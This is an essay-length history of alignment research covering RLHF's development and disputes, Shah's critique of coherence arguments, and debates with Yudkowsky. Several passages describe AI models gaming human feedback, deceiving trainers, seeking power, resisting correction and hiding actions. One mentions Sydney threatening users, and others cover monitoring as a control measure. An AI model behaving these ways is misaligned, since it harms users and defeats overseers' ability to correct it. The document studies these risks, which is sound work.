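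A reward model is only reliable for outputs similar to the ones people have judged. With a language model, researchers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts too far from its original behaviour. Otherwise the language model may produce strange text that the reward model scores highly but a person would hate.

Christiano told Filan he was interested in RLHF because it was the most basic technique of its kind and made clear the underlying assumption that a person can tell which of two behaviours is better. Christiano intended iterated amplification for cases where a person can't.

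Christiano considered using feedback simulated by a program for the first experiment, which would have been enough to show that a practical amount of feedback could work. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that going straight to real human feedback would be more compelling.

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published their paper on learning from human preferences in June 2017. They trained a program on simulated robot tasks and Atari video games without giving it the score. Instead, people watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. After about 700 comparisons on the robot tasks, the program did nearly as well as one trained on the true score. With 5,500 comparisons on the Atari games, it learned most of them to some extent and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a few, but fell short on others.

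The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task they had no score for. This took 900 comparisons, or less than an hour of one person's time. Overall, people judged less than 1% of what the programs did.

The doubters were wrong about the cost, at least for simple tasks that a person can judge at a glance. In the same line of work, the simulated claw that only appeared to grasp a ball showed that Christiano's less boring worry was also real.

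### From simulated robots to language models

Doubts about cost were probably not the only obstacle to practical work, which moved more slowly after June 2017 than Christiano expected. He planned to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a first version of amplification by the end of that year. He later judged that both forecasts were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

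In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher who later led work on the first GPT model, helped Christiano build a prototype. It used an LSTM, an older kind of language network, and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time and was even more convinced that language models were the most important place to try these ideas. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure while colleagues were still developing GPT-2. The team finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. His team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and Ryan Lowe eventually led the effort to deploy it.

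In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano said his big miscalculation was expecting debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and methods that break tasks into parts to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was off by about two orders of magnitude. The argument against his impact that he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3, so he could have let other people develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas better suited to small models.

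This delay differed from the one before 2017. The people at OpenAI were already convinced, and they had salaries, computers and colleagues who built language models. Their progress was still slow because the engineering took longer than they expected and the models were too weak for the more ambitious ideas. None of the four explanations quite covers this, though honest uncertainty comes closest, since nobody knew how large a model the methods needed.

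Christiano's history also gives some support to the institutional explanation, although he doesn't draw that conclusion himself. Applying RLHF to language models required access to the models and the means to train them, which few employers could offer in 2018. A researcher elsewhere would have found it hard to do the same work, even if they fully agreed with his 2016 essay.

OpenAI published its best-known result with the method, InstructGPT, in early 2022. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might answer a user's question with more questions. OpenAI paid labelers to write examples of good answers and to compare the model's outputs. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then applied RLHF.

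The labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model almost certainly contained less knowledge, but the labelers preferred it because it did more of what people asked, which is close to what Christiano means by alignment. OpenAI cautioned that it had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

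### Why he started with a simple method

Christiano traced his defence of RLHF to beliefs he already held in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it towards the actions they rated highly. He expected trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate, and because a model might behave well in training and then act against its operators too quickly for anyone to stop it. But he didn't know whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, and most of the possible fixes also involved learning from expensive human judgements, so somebody had to get the basic version working.

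Christiano thought it was hard to interest people in a speculative failure of RLHF when nobody had built RLHF or seen the failure, especially if they could already see plenty of ordinary bad behaviour. Once researchers had a working system, they could check which failures really happened. He believed that the safety community was "taking weak arguments too seriously" and that there was a lot nobody could know without experiments.

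In the 2023 post, Christiano also criticized earlier alignment research, writing that a lot of it dealt with problems that RLHF solves while missing the important ways in which RLHF fails. When a reader asked for an example, he named inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they act. He said that in many cases its main advantage was that it needed less data, and that its conclusions about people's preferences were predictably worse than those of RLHF. If human feedback turned out to be affordable, much of that work was unnecessary. This is again consistent with researchers being honestly uncertain, since they were preparing for a shortage of feedback that nobody had measured.

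Christiano also valued practical work for the engineering experience it gave. He complained that Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, but lacked experience getting complicated things to work. Some of those plans weren't much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters, and engineers could build them in small steps. He thought the alternative was an alignment community that avoided any problem whose solution would make AI useful, and perhaps avoided engineering altogether. He was describing, in 2023, where his critics' position would lead. Although this comes close to accusing them of rejecting practical work as a matter of doctrine, he didn't claim that the field had chosen this path before 2017.

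Some people believed that the whole approach could never work, in which case the first step was worthless and only obscured that fact. Christiano conceded that this objection would be powerful if true, but replied that almost all of the arguments for it applied to AI beyond human level, and nobody knew how far beyond. He also considered it an open empirical question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He wrote that the existing arguments might justify a 50% probability that they would, but not 90%.

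Christiano's defence is weakest on timing. He developed RLHF early so that researchers could move on to harder problems, but he misjudged how soon they could do so. They couldn't make much progress on the more ambitious methods until the models improved, which made the early start less valuable.

### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Other critics accepted that RLHF made models do what people ask, but objected that this also made them easier to sell, and that the sales would fund stronger models. Christiano replied that RLHF wasn't very important to companies' profits yet. He said that imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good examples, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially.

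In a footnote he added long afterwards, Christiano made what he called a wild guess about his own effect. He put himself among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in 2017–2020, but not among the top ten, because of his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These estimates agree, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

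Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this so soon after the success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. He also remembered Christiano predicting that RLHF wouldn't have such a large commercial effect, though he said he might have the details wrong.

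Christiano answered that ChatGPT became famous because OpenAI had built it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought it would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. As evidence he pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained only the second with full RLHF, and the comparisons he had seen showed that model to be better, but only modestly.

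This comparison can't show that human feedback as a whole added little, because both models learned from people's judgements. Other commenters explained that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, which some people would also call a form of RLHF. The models differed mainly in whether OpenAI also used a reward model and reinforcement learning, so the comparison may show that those steps added little.

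Ngo returned to the dispute in *What just happened?* (2026), where he called Christiano's arguments "very suspect" and endorsed Habryka's objections. His main evidence was that labelers preferred an InstructGPT model to one more than a hundred times its size, which makes it hard to believe that the training method makes little difference.

RLHF made a large difference compared with no fine-tuning, but Christiano's claim was about RLHF compared with supervised learning. Ngo describes the larger model in the comparison as having had supervised fine-tuning, which would answer Christiano directly. However, OpenAI's headline result was a comparison with GPT-3 itself, which had no training on the labelers' data, so it combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. In OpenAI's fuller tests, the labelers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then the supervised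 models, then the models trained with RLHF. RLHF therefore improved on supervised learning, but it accounts for only part of the gap between plain GPT-3 and the RLHF models.

The result may also be overfitted to the labelers. Labelers supplied the comparisons used to train the models and also judged the outcome, so InstructGPT could have won partly by learning what this group happened to like, such as a certain length or tone. OpenAI checked this by asking labelers who hadn't produced any of the training data, and found similar preferences. This reduces the concern, but the new labelers came from the same suppliers, so their agreement is only weak evidence that paying customers would see an equally large improvement.

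Habryka and Ngo both cited Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, which soon began insulting and threatening its users. Ngo says that Sydney wasn't trained with RLHF, and takes its behaviour as a sign that RLHF was important for making ChatGPT pleasant to use. When Habryka first raised the example, he was relying on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen about how Microsoft had trained it. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant material for it to find. One commenter thought that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but doubted it enough to suggest a bet. Sydney is probably better evidence that RLHF prevents very bad answers than that it improves typical ones, though preventing very bad answers may matter more to a company worried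 about its reputation.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it had seemed once they estimated the size of the effect. Habryka estimated total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He thought the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen. These figures are for the whole release, so RLHF's share is smaller, and much smaller if Christiano is right about supervised learning.

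Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about what would have happened without Christiano. Christiano was confident that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might not have done the work if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. He added that the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Ngo makes the same point about the launch of ChatGPT, arguing that the people most likely to do it if OpenAI didn't were also researchers who said they cared about alignment, and who were also telling themselves that someone else would do it anyway. This is a good objection to alignment researchers as a group using that excuse, but it doesn't settle what companies with no interest in alignment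 would have done a few years later.

Ngo was harshest about Christiano's argument from "overhangs". Christiano had written that if researchers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake. Ngo replied that people in AI safety tended to pick whichever ingredient of progress they wanted to speed up and assume that some other ingredient would keep the overall pace down. If they do this for algorithms, investment and public awareness, nothing remains to slow progress later. This criticism applies to a habit of reasoning and doesn't show that RLHF did much harm. But anyone who appeals to overhangs needs to identify the bottleneck and explain why it will last.

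The dispute suggests another possible reason for the slow turn, which none of the four explanations quite describes. A researcher could believe that neural networks would lead to powerful AI and that people could align them, yet refuse to work on them for fear of making them more useful. By 2023 this worry was common enough that Christiano spent much of his post answering it. He didn't say it had kept anyone away from practical work in 2016 or 2017, when few people expected alignment research to produce a commercial success.

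### His view in 2026

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI and can halt a model's release. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He remained a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, where he is to recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Ngo was among those who criticized the appointment.

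Christiano wrote in a statement at the time that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. To reach that total, the risk would have to average about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he seems to expect the danger to grow. He said he gave the figures to convey roughly how big he thought the problem was and had no precise model behind them.

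Christiano worried that developers might fully automate AI research within several months or several years, and that the automated researchers could then improve their own successors. In that case, he thought, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the previous nine years or so. He also worried that developers were using reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward, which might teach the agents to seek power, resist human control and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents had made this danger more than theoretical.

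The 4% and 15% aren't directly comparable with his older numbers, because they cover only three years and the older ones covered the whole future. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10% worse in expectation, and in 2021 he gave Filan a figure of 10–20%. His expectations about timing are easier to compare. In 2021 he saw a 5–10% chance that within ten years AI would be able to do most of what people do, much faster. Five years later he thought AI might take over AI research within months.

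Christiano hasn't said that he was wrong to work on prosaic AI. The danger he described in 2026 is much like the one in his 2016 essay, but he now puts more weight on coordination. He wrote that keeping the risk acceptable would require agreement within and between countries, but that a single company could help by improving its safeguards, sharing evidence about risks and slowing down where necessary.

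His statement doesn't explain why alignment is behind, so it supports none of the four explanations. A late start on current methods could be part of the reason. The field may also have started early enough but found the problem harder than he had hoped, or AI may have improved too fast for any research programme to keep up.

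## Rohin Shah's account of the field and of his own views

Rohin Shah has spent years weighing other people's arguments about AI risk, but he has said little directly about why the field was slow to work on neural networks, and he hasn't endorsed any of the four explanations outright. In 2018, as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, he criticized one of the main reasons for studying idealized agents, but he doubted that deep reinforcement learning alone would lead to powerful AI. By August 2019 he thought current techniques might well do so within two decades. In 2025 he co-led a Google DeepMind safety plan that takes prosaic AI as its starting point.

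### Coherence arguments

Many alignment researchers expected any sufficiently advanced AI to look like a utility maximizer, no matter how its makers built it. They relied partly on coherence arguments, according to which an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes do worse by its own standards than it could have.

In the usual illustration, an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for the original apple. The agent now has the apple it started with and three cents less.

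John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a more general result. If an agent's choices between gambles satisfy a few conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, some utility function U assigns every outcome a number such that the agent always picks the gamble with the highest expected value of U. For example, if one outcome is worth 10 and another 0, an even chance of each is worth 5, so the agent prefers that gamble to getting an outcome worth 4 for sure.

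People who worried about AI then argued that a human shouldn't expect to catch a superintelligent system wasting its money on fruit, because the system could have noticed the mistake too. They concluded that a superintelligence would look to us like a utility maximizer, and that a powerful one with a slightly wrong utility function might be catastrophic, as in Bostrom's paperclip example.

If this works, there is good reason to begin with ideal agents, because you would know something important about a superintelligence without knowing whether it was a neural network or a set of logical rules.

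### A robot that only twitches

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), part of a series on value learning, Shah argued that the conclusion of coherence arguments is much weaker than it sounds, because every possible pattern of behavior maximizes some utility function.

Take any agent and write down its policy π, the rule that fixes what it does after any history h of observations and actions. Now define

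U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

The agent scores a point whenever it does what it was going to do anyway. No other policy can score higher at any step.

Shah's example was a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it acts three times, and each time it could twitch, make coffee or break into a bank's computers. If each twitch scores one point and anything else scores zero, twitching every time earns the highest possible score. The robot therefore counts as a perfect utility maximizer, and nobody can take money from it through a series of trades, even though it doesn't want anything.

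A researcher who had helped publish the construction earlier pointed out in the comments that the sum needs a small correction. For example, the robot's motor might burn out after three steps, but last for ten if the robot spent the first one oiling it. The robot could then score 9 by oiling the motor and twitching nine times, but only 3 by twitching from the start, so always twitching would no longer maximize the sum. The solution is to score whole histories, giving 1 to a history in which every action matches the policy and 0 to any other. A robot that oils its motor then scores 0 however long it lasts. Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming that the robot never stops.

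Another reader worried that the robot might still be dangerous, since it would need resources to keep twitching. Shah answered that this would be true of a robot that was *trying* to twitch as much as possible, but his was more like a random number generator wired to motors. If it broke down, you could say that breaking down at that exact moment had the highest utility under its utility function.

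The trick depends on defining the utility function over entire histories. An agent that trades its way back to the same apple with three cents less may then be getting what it wants, because it may like the cycle of trades itself. If utility depends only on a snapshot of the world, that agent is worse off, assuming it likes money. The theorem has stronger implications for utility functions over snapshots, but Shah saw no reason to assume in advance that an AI would care only about snapshots. He also noted that such functions can't capture everything people care about.

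He made a similar point about slightly wrong utility functions. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and someone accidentally assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, the function is slightly wrong but nobody dies. The frightening examples involve systems with slightly wrong *goals*, and the coherence arguments don't show that a system must have goals.

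Shah did not mean any of this to show that AI would be safe. He fully agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, and he expected that a system with an explicit utility function inside it would usually pursue goals. But these are claims about what people build, and they don't follow from a theorem about rational choice.

### What this does to the case for starting with theory

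Shah's argument weakens one version of the doctrine explanation. A researcher who believed they could work out from mathematics alone what any superintelligence would be like had little need to study neural networks. But if the mathematics is compatible with a twitching robot, the researcher has to ask how people will train powerful systems and how training affects them, and neural networks are an obvious place to look. This is an inference, since Shah was criticizing an argument for AI risk, not MIRI's choice of research.

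It also leaves much of MIRI's case intact. Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory in 2014 mainly because good behavior in tests can't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. That worry applies to any system that searches hard for solutions, whether or not a theorem implies that it must have goals.

One reviewer accepted Shah's mathematics but drew almost the opposite lesson about research, that the theorem's weakness was a reason to do more theory. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky had only meant that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it should maximize expected utility. The reviewer also thought people would probably need goal-directed AI to defend themselves against other goal-directed AI, so it made sense to look for better assumptions for studying such agents.

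About a year after publishing the post, Shah wrote that he was somewhat sad it was still important. He had thought its point was obvious once somebody made it, but the alignment community didn't seem to believe it yet. He thought some of Yudkowsky's talks and essays seemed to make the stronger claim. Others disagreed, and Shah declined to pursue the question of fault, saying it didn't really matter whether the claim was there because readers came away with that impression. He also said the post would have been extremely useful to him a little over two years earlier.

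That is the closest Shah comes to supporting the doctrine explanation. He describes a mistaken belief that was common in the field and that he seems to have picked up as a newcomer. But he doesn't say the belief kept anyone away from neural networks, and a person could easily hold it while training them.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky answered the post years later, when people were arguing about it on Twitter again. He thought it missed how the original argument worked. He argued that if you train an AI in almost any environment that grades it on later outcomes, the training will penalize strategies that go in circles. Evolution does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. You can invent an agent with an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference.

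Shah had already replied to objections of this kind. Many people had told him that he was missing the point of arguments about utility maximizers, and he said that he was missing it deliberately. He wanted a reason to assume that an AI cares about the state of the world before reasoning from that assumption. He could think of some, for example that people will want goal-directed agents, or that training on hard tasks will happen to produce a core of general intelligence. If somebody gave a reason like that, he already agreed with them.

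The two positions are closer than Yudkowsky's tone suggests, because his answer gives just such a reason. But that reason is a claim about what reinforcement learning does to a learning system. It may well be true, and developers now train their models heavily on outcomes, but researchers have to train systems and examine them to find out how far it holds. Yudkowsky's defense therefore strengthens the theorists' argument about danger while weakening their case for ignoring practical work.

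Others took positions in between. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo found Shah broadly correct but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. Grace argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence still pushes systems towards having goals, even if it doesn't guarantee them. For example, a system with some goals and some pointless habits could notice that the habits get in the way and remove them. When a commenter suggested this mechanism to Shah, he thought it seemed right, though he was somewhat uneasy about dividing an AI into parts.

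*There are no coherence theorems*, a post from February 2023, rejects an earlier step. The theorems people usually cite apply only to agents whose preferences are already complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone torn between two careers, who would still be torn if one paid an extra hundred dollars, doesn't have complete preferences. So the theorems don't show that every agent that avoids wasteful choices must maximize expected utility. Shah agreed about what the main theorem implies, but apparently thought that leaving out the completeness condition had done little harm.

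### Shah's estimates in 2019

Shah gave his fullest set of estimates in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from 6 August 2019:

- about a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists (people who give priority to the long-run future) did nothing more about it
- about a 50% chance of human-level AI within two decades
- a 30–40% chance of getting it within two decades using essentially current techniques
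- a 70% chance of doom, or maybe more, if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week

He called the first figure extremely rough and felt it was overconfident, but it still seemed right to him. It left out other ways AI might ruin the future, such as people slowly handing over the economy to machines that never deceive anyone. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called the 90% "unusually large". Shah described himself as optimistic by the standards of alignment researchers but perhaps pessimistic by those of the general public.

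The second and third figures together imply that Shah thought there was a 60–80% chance that human-level AI would come from current techniques if it arrived within two decades. By current techniques he meant roughly the deep learning found in textbooks and conference papers of the day, with a lot of computing power. Christiano had needed only a 10% chance for his 2016 argument.

Shah had been much more doubtful not long before. In a later exchange about his 2018 series, he said that when he wrote it he hadn't thought "just doing" deep reinforcement learning would lead to human-level AI, but that he now gave it more of a chance. This change had also made him think powerful AI was more likely to have goals.

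That admission is probably the best evidence from Shah for honest uncertainty. He had no attachment to agent foundations and was already criticizing its assumptions, but in 2018 he still doubted that current methods would be enough. GPT-3 did not change his mind, since it came out after he had already changed it. He doubted that the method would work, whereas Yudkowsky believed that nobody could align the result.

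### What he took from real systems

Shah told AI Impacts that most of the classic arguments divided an AI into an objective and a general intelligence that could pursue any objective it was given. He said current neural networks didn't seem to work like that. Gradient descent had given them a collection of habits that tended to earn high reward, and they followed these habits without calculating what would earn the most.

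Shah expected this to change to some extent. He gave the example of a search for a program that plays tic-tac-toe. At first the search finds simple rules, such as taking the center square and blocking an opponent who has two in a row. Eventually it may find a program that plays out every possible game in advance and picks a move that can't lose. That program does its own searching, and researchers call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Shah thought there was about a 70% chance that human-level AI built with current techniques would be a mesa-optimizer.

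But he expected such a system to be an optimizer the way humans are, with a mishmash of drives pointing roughly in one direction. People seek money and power as means to other ends, but not relentlessly, and you can sometimes talk them into different goals. Shah said this mostly reduced his confidence in the existing arguments for danger, and didn't give him an argument for safety. When an interviewer objected that a human with enormous power could still be dangerous, he agreed.

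He also guessed that AI would become easier to understand as it improved. An image classifier trained on a narrow task can rely on strange concepts, and he recalled one that seemed to contain a detector for "lemon tennis balls". Concepts such as cause, object and deception should be useful to a system that has to deal with the whole world. Researchers might then be able to find, for instance, the part of the network that detects deception. He said this was largely intuition, and that hardly anyone had debated it.

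Shah expected developers to train an AI on a very wide range of tasks, so that it wouldn't have to generalize far beyond its training. GPT-3 appeared the following year and fits that broad outline quite well. He had guessed that training would probably use reinforcement learning, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text.

### Ordinary engineering

Shah's optimism depended most on gradual progress. If AI systems improve step by step, they should fail in small ways before they can fail in catastrophic ones, and researchers can learn from the small failures. He emphasized that gradual progress could still be fast in calendar time. A system twice as capable as a human would be followed by one three times as capable, and nobody would suddenly release one ten thousand times as capable.

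He also trusted researchers to fix the underlying problem instead of hiding the symptom. For example, he said, once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, researchers did a great deal of work on fairness. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

Deception, however, is harder to detect than unfairness, and Shah thought that almost any route to extinction would involve it. He found it strange to suppose that an AI would deceive people catastrophically before anyone had caught an earlier system deceiving them. An interviewer suggested that researchers might mistake an early deception for an ordinary malfunction, and Shah said he had no particular argument that this couldn't happen. His case is weakest here, because a step-by-step approach only helps if people recognize what went wrong at each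 step.

Shah meant his 90% to apply even to a world in which the AI safety field vanished, leaving only its past work and the conscientious researchers who would have been working on AI anyway. This view is very different from MIRI's. If ordinary researchers would fix most problems as they arose, the field's slow turn to deep learning did much less harm than it would have if a solution had to be ready beforehand. Shah didn't draw this conclusion, and he didn't say that his optimism had made him or anyone else less inclined to do practical work.

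In 2019 Shah was mainly trying to get AI researchers to think about systems that work alongside people, not trying to solve alignment itself. He said this was because for a while he hadn't been able to see any alignment research that felt useful for him to do. By then he saw more possibilities, but he said he would probably finish his thesis before switching.

This is limited evidence about one person, but it fits none of the four explanations neatly. The need to finish a PhD is an institutional reason. The lack of useful ideas sounds more like uncertainty, but about what to do rather than what kind of AI would arrive.

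### Disagreements with MIRI

When AI Impacts asked Shah where he disagreed with MIRI, he named gradual progress, utility maximizers and the conscientiousness of AI researchers. He also named a deeper disagreement about what Ngo had called "realism about rationality" in 2018. On this view, intelligence has an ideal form that people could in principle discover and write down as a program. Shah's view was much closer to that of the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky in 2008 that intelligence is a messy collection of methods for particular tasks.

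Taylor had found much the same split between MIRI and Christiano in 2017. Shah also thought that proving an AI system was aligned or beneficial would be basically impossible, though he wasn't sure MIRI thought this was necessary.

Shah said he had never managed to resolve the disagreement with MIRI about the nature of intelligence, and he predicted that more conversations wouldn't help much. He didn't accuse MIRI of holding up the field. His account makes an honest difference of judgement at least as plausible as stubbornness, since neither side had evidence that should have persuaded the other.

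### The argument with Yudkowsky in 2021

Shah tried again in November 2021, after summarizing a debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo for his newsletter. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) reproduces their emails and chat.

Three years after the twitching robot, Shah was in "violent agreement" that the frightening thing was consequentialist reasoning, meaning planning that looks ahead to outcomes and finds ways around obstacles. He also agreed that people would end up building systems that did it. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky because he thought partial measures might keep AI safe long enough to be useful, that training might produce good enough goals without much special effort, and that developers would coordinate somewhat to avoid the riskiest projects. He gave no percentages this time, saying only that the first two were "non-trivially probable".

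Yudkowsky complained that optimists stayed vague. They would imagine an AI that "helps" with alignment research, thinking of something brilliant when asked if it was useful and something harmless when asked if it was safe. He asked Shah what a safe, narrow AI could actually do. Shah offered three examples:

- an AI assistant that examines a neural network and gives its neurons names that people can understand
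- one that works out how the network performs its calculations and rewrites it as readable computer code
- one that searches for situations in which another AI would do something people would rate as bad, so that researchers can train against them or use them as tests

Yudkowsky saw this as just the usual plan of trying clever tricks on neural networks. He thought better tools might show that a system was planning to kill everyone, but researchers would still not know how to build one that wasn't. Shah pointed out that his third example was a way of changing the system, though he expected Yudkowsky to call that a trick too.

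Yudkowsky said he had a list of such ideas. He reckoned that testing 60 of them might yield three that worked, given the usual success rate of about 5%. He hadn't tried them because the effective altruism community, which supplied much of the field's money and people, had no facilities he was willing to use for testing machine-learning ideas. He called it an "impossible event" that such facilities would be available.

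This remark is more direct evidence about the slow turn than anything Shah says in the exchange. The best-known pessimist about current methods said he would have tried some experiments on neural networks if he had somebody to run them, which supports the personnel and institutional explanations. It is less clear how hard he would have pushed for the experiments, since he expected the world to end even if three of the ideas worked.

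Shah and Yudkowsky made the most progress on how training generalizes. Shah proposed training an AI on many ordinary situations, such as replying to emails, with people judging the replies. Yudkowsky said that any task powerful enough to save the world would be completely unlike those. Shah agreed but said this gave no strong reason to expect either success or failure. He argued that nobody would conclude that a self-driving system trained only on blue cars was bound to fail with red ones.

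Yudkowsky expected an AI's ability to plan to carry over to new conditions, much as humans evolved on the savannah but can work in space. He expected its corrigibility, or willingness to let people correct it, not to carry over. He cited Soares's example of planning to send a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. A good enough planner will also plan to stop people from filling the room with fog. In the same way, a system that is good at reaching its goal will tend to treat human correction as another obstacle.

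Shah wasn't sure why Yudkowsky held this view so strongly. One reason was that MIRI had tried to design corrigible agents in its early years and kept finding that corrigibility conflicted with coherent planning. Yudkowsky's pessimism was therefore partly a result of theoretical work. This makes it look less like a fixed doctrine, but it also gave people who distrusted MIRI's models of ideal agents less reason to share it.

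### Prosaic AI as company policy

Shah was working at DeepMind by the time of this exchange. *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2023, placed him somewhere in the middle on AI risk. He was troubled by the ways AI could go wrong but not convinced there were very strong reasons to expect a terrible outcome.

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long research plan that Shah co-led. It addresses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match very skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. Shah and his colleagues assume, among other things, that the current paradigm will continue, so developers will keep producing stronger AI by applying more computing power and data to learning and search. They see no reason for progress under this paradigm to stop at human level.

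This is very close to Christiano's idea of prosaic AI. Christiano had argued only that prosaic AI was likely enough to deserve attention, while Shah and his colleagues make it a working assumption for their whole plan. They had a practical reason to do so, since a company needs safeguards for the models it is building. The assumption therefore shows how the field's priorities had changed by 2025, but does little to explain why they hadn't changed earlier.

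To prevent misalignment, the plan calls for using AI systems to help people judge the behavior of other AI systems, an approach that draws much from Christiano's work on scalable oversight. It also calls for training models to behave well in a wider range of situations. In case a model is misaligned anyway, developers would monitor what it does and limit what it can access.

The plan also assumes that AI will improve without very large, sudden jumps. This expectation was Shah's most important reason for optimism in 2019. Gradual progress would let developers test each safeguard on a system only slightly weaker than the next one. After a sudden jump, they might have to rely on safeguards that nobody had tried on a system nearly as capable.

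## Accounts from researchers in machine learning and at AI companies

Some of the people who later led practical alignment work told MIRI in 2013 what they thought was wrong with its approach. On 27 October, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met three outsiders, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky, to argue about MIRI's strategy. Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He later managed Christiano at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. Steinhardt was a Stanford graduate student in computer science. Karnofsky was co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy.

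MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements the following January, along with an edited transcript, which owes nothing to hindsight about language models.

### Whether safety can come later

In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser guessed that the fastest route to powerful AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms" rather than theory. But he thought a safe system would need a very different design. He compared it to autopilot software, which engineers plan from the start so that they can guarantee certain things about its behavior. Yudkowsky said he didn't know of a way to make a powerful system safe if it was built out of arbitrary parts, and he wasn't counting on there being one.

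This supports the doctrine explanation about as well as the 2014 agenda does. MIRI's director thought that machine learning would probably produce advanced AI first, but MIRI still planned for another kind of system because its leaders doubted that anyone could make machine learning systems safe.

Steinhardt wasn't convinced that developers had to build safety in from the beginning. He thought they could add it to an existing system if researchers had done a lot of technical work on safety. With less research, somebody would have to persuade every developer to build it in from the start. MIRI's plan therefore needed less research but far more outreach.

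Amodei asked whether a safe AI could include a hypothetical Google vision system, built with a neural network, that was about as good as a human's but whose exact workings nobody could explain. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, as long as the network only supplied beliefs about the world and did not influence how the AI rewrote itself. He would worry much more about running the algorithms of the time on "a moon-sized computer". So in 2013 he accepted neural networks as components, but objected to letting an opaque learning process determine a powerful system's goals and plans.

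They spent the most time on what testing can prove. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistics for what they actually guarantee. If you take a thousand balls from a well-mixed barrel and none is defective, you can trust the next one. (If you know nothing about the failure rate beforehand, the standard estimate after n successes and no failures is a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next one fails, or 1 in 1,002 here.) But he argued that once an AI becomes far more intelligent than its makers, its behavior is no longer drawn from the same barrel.

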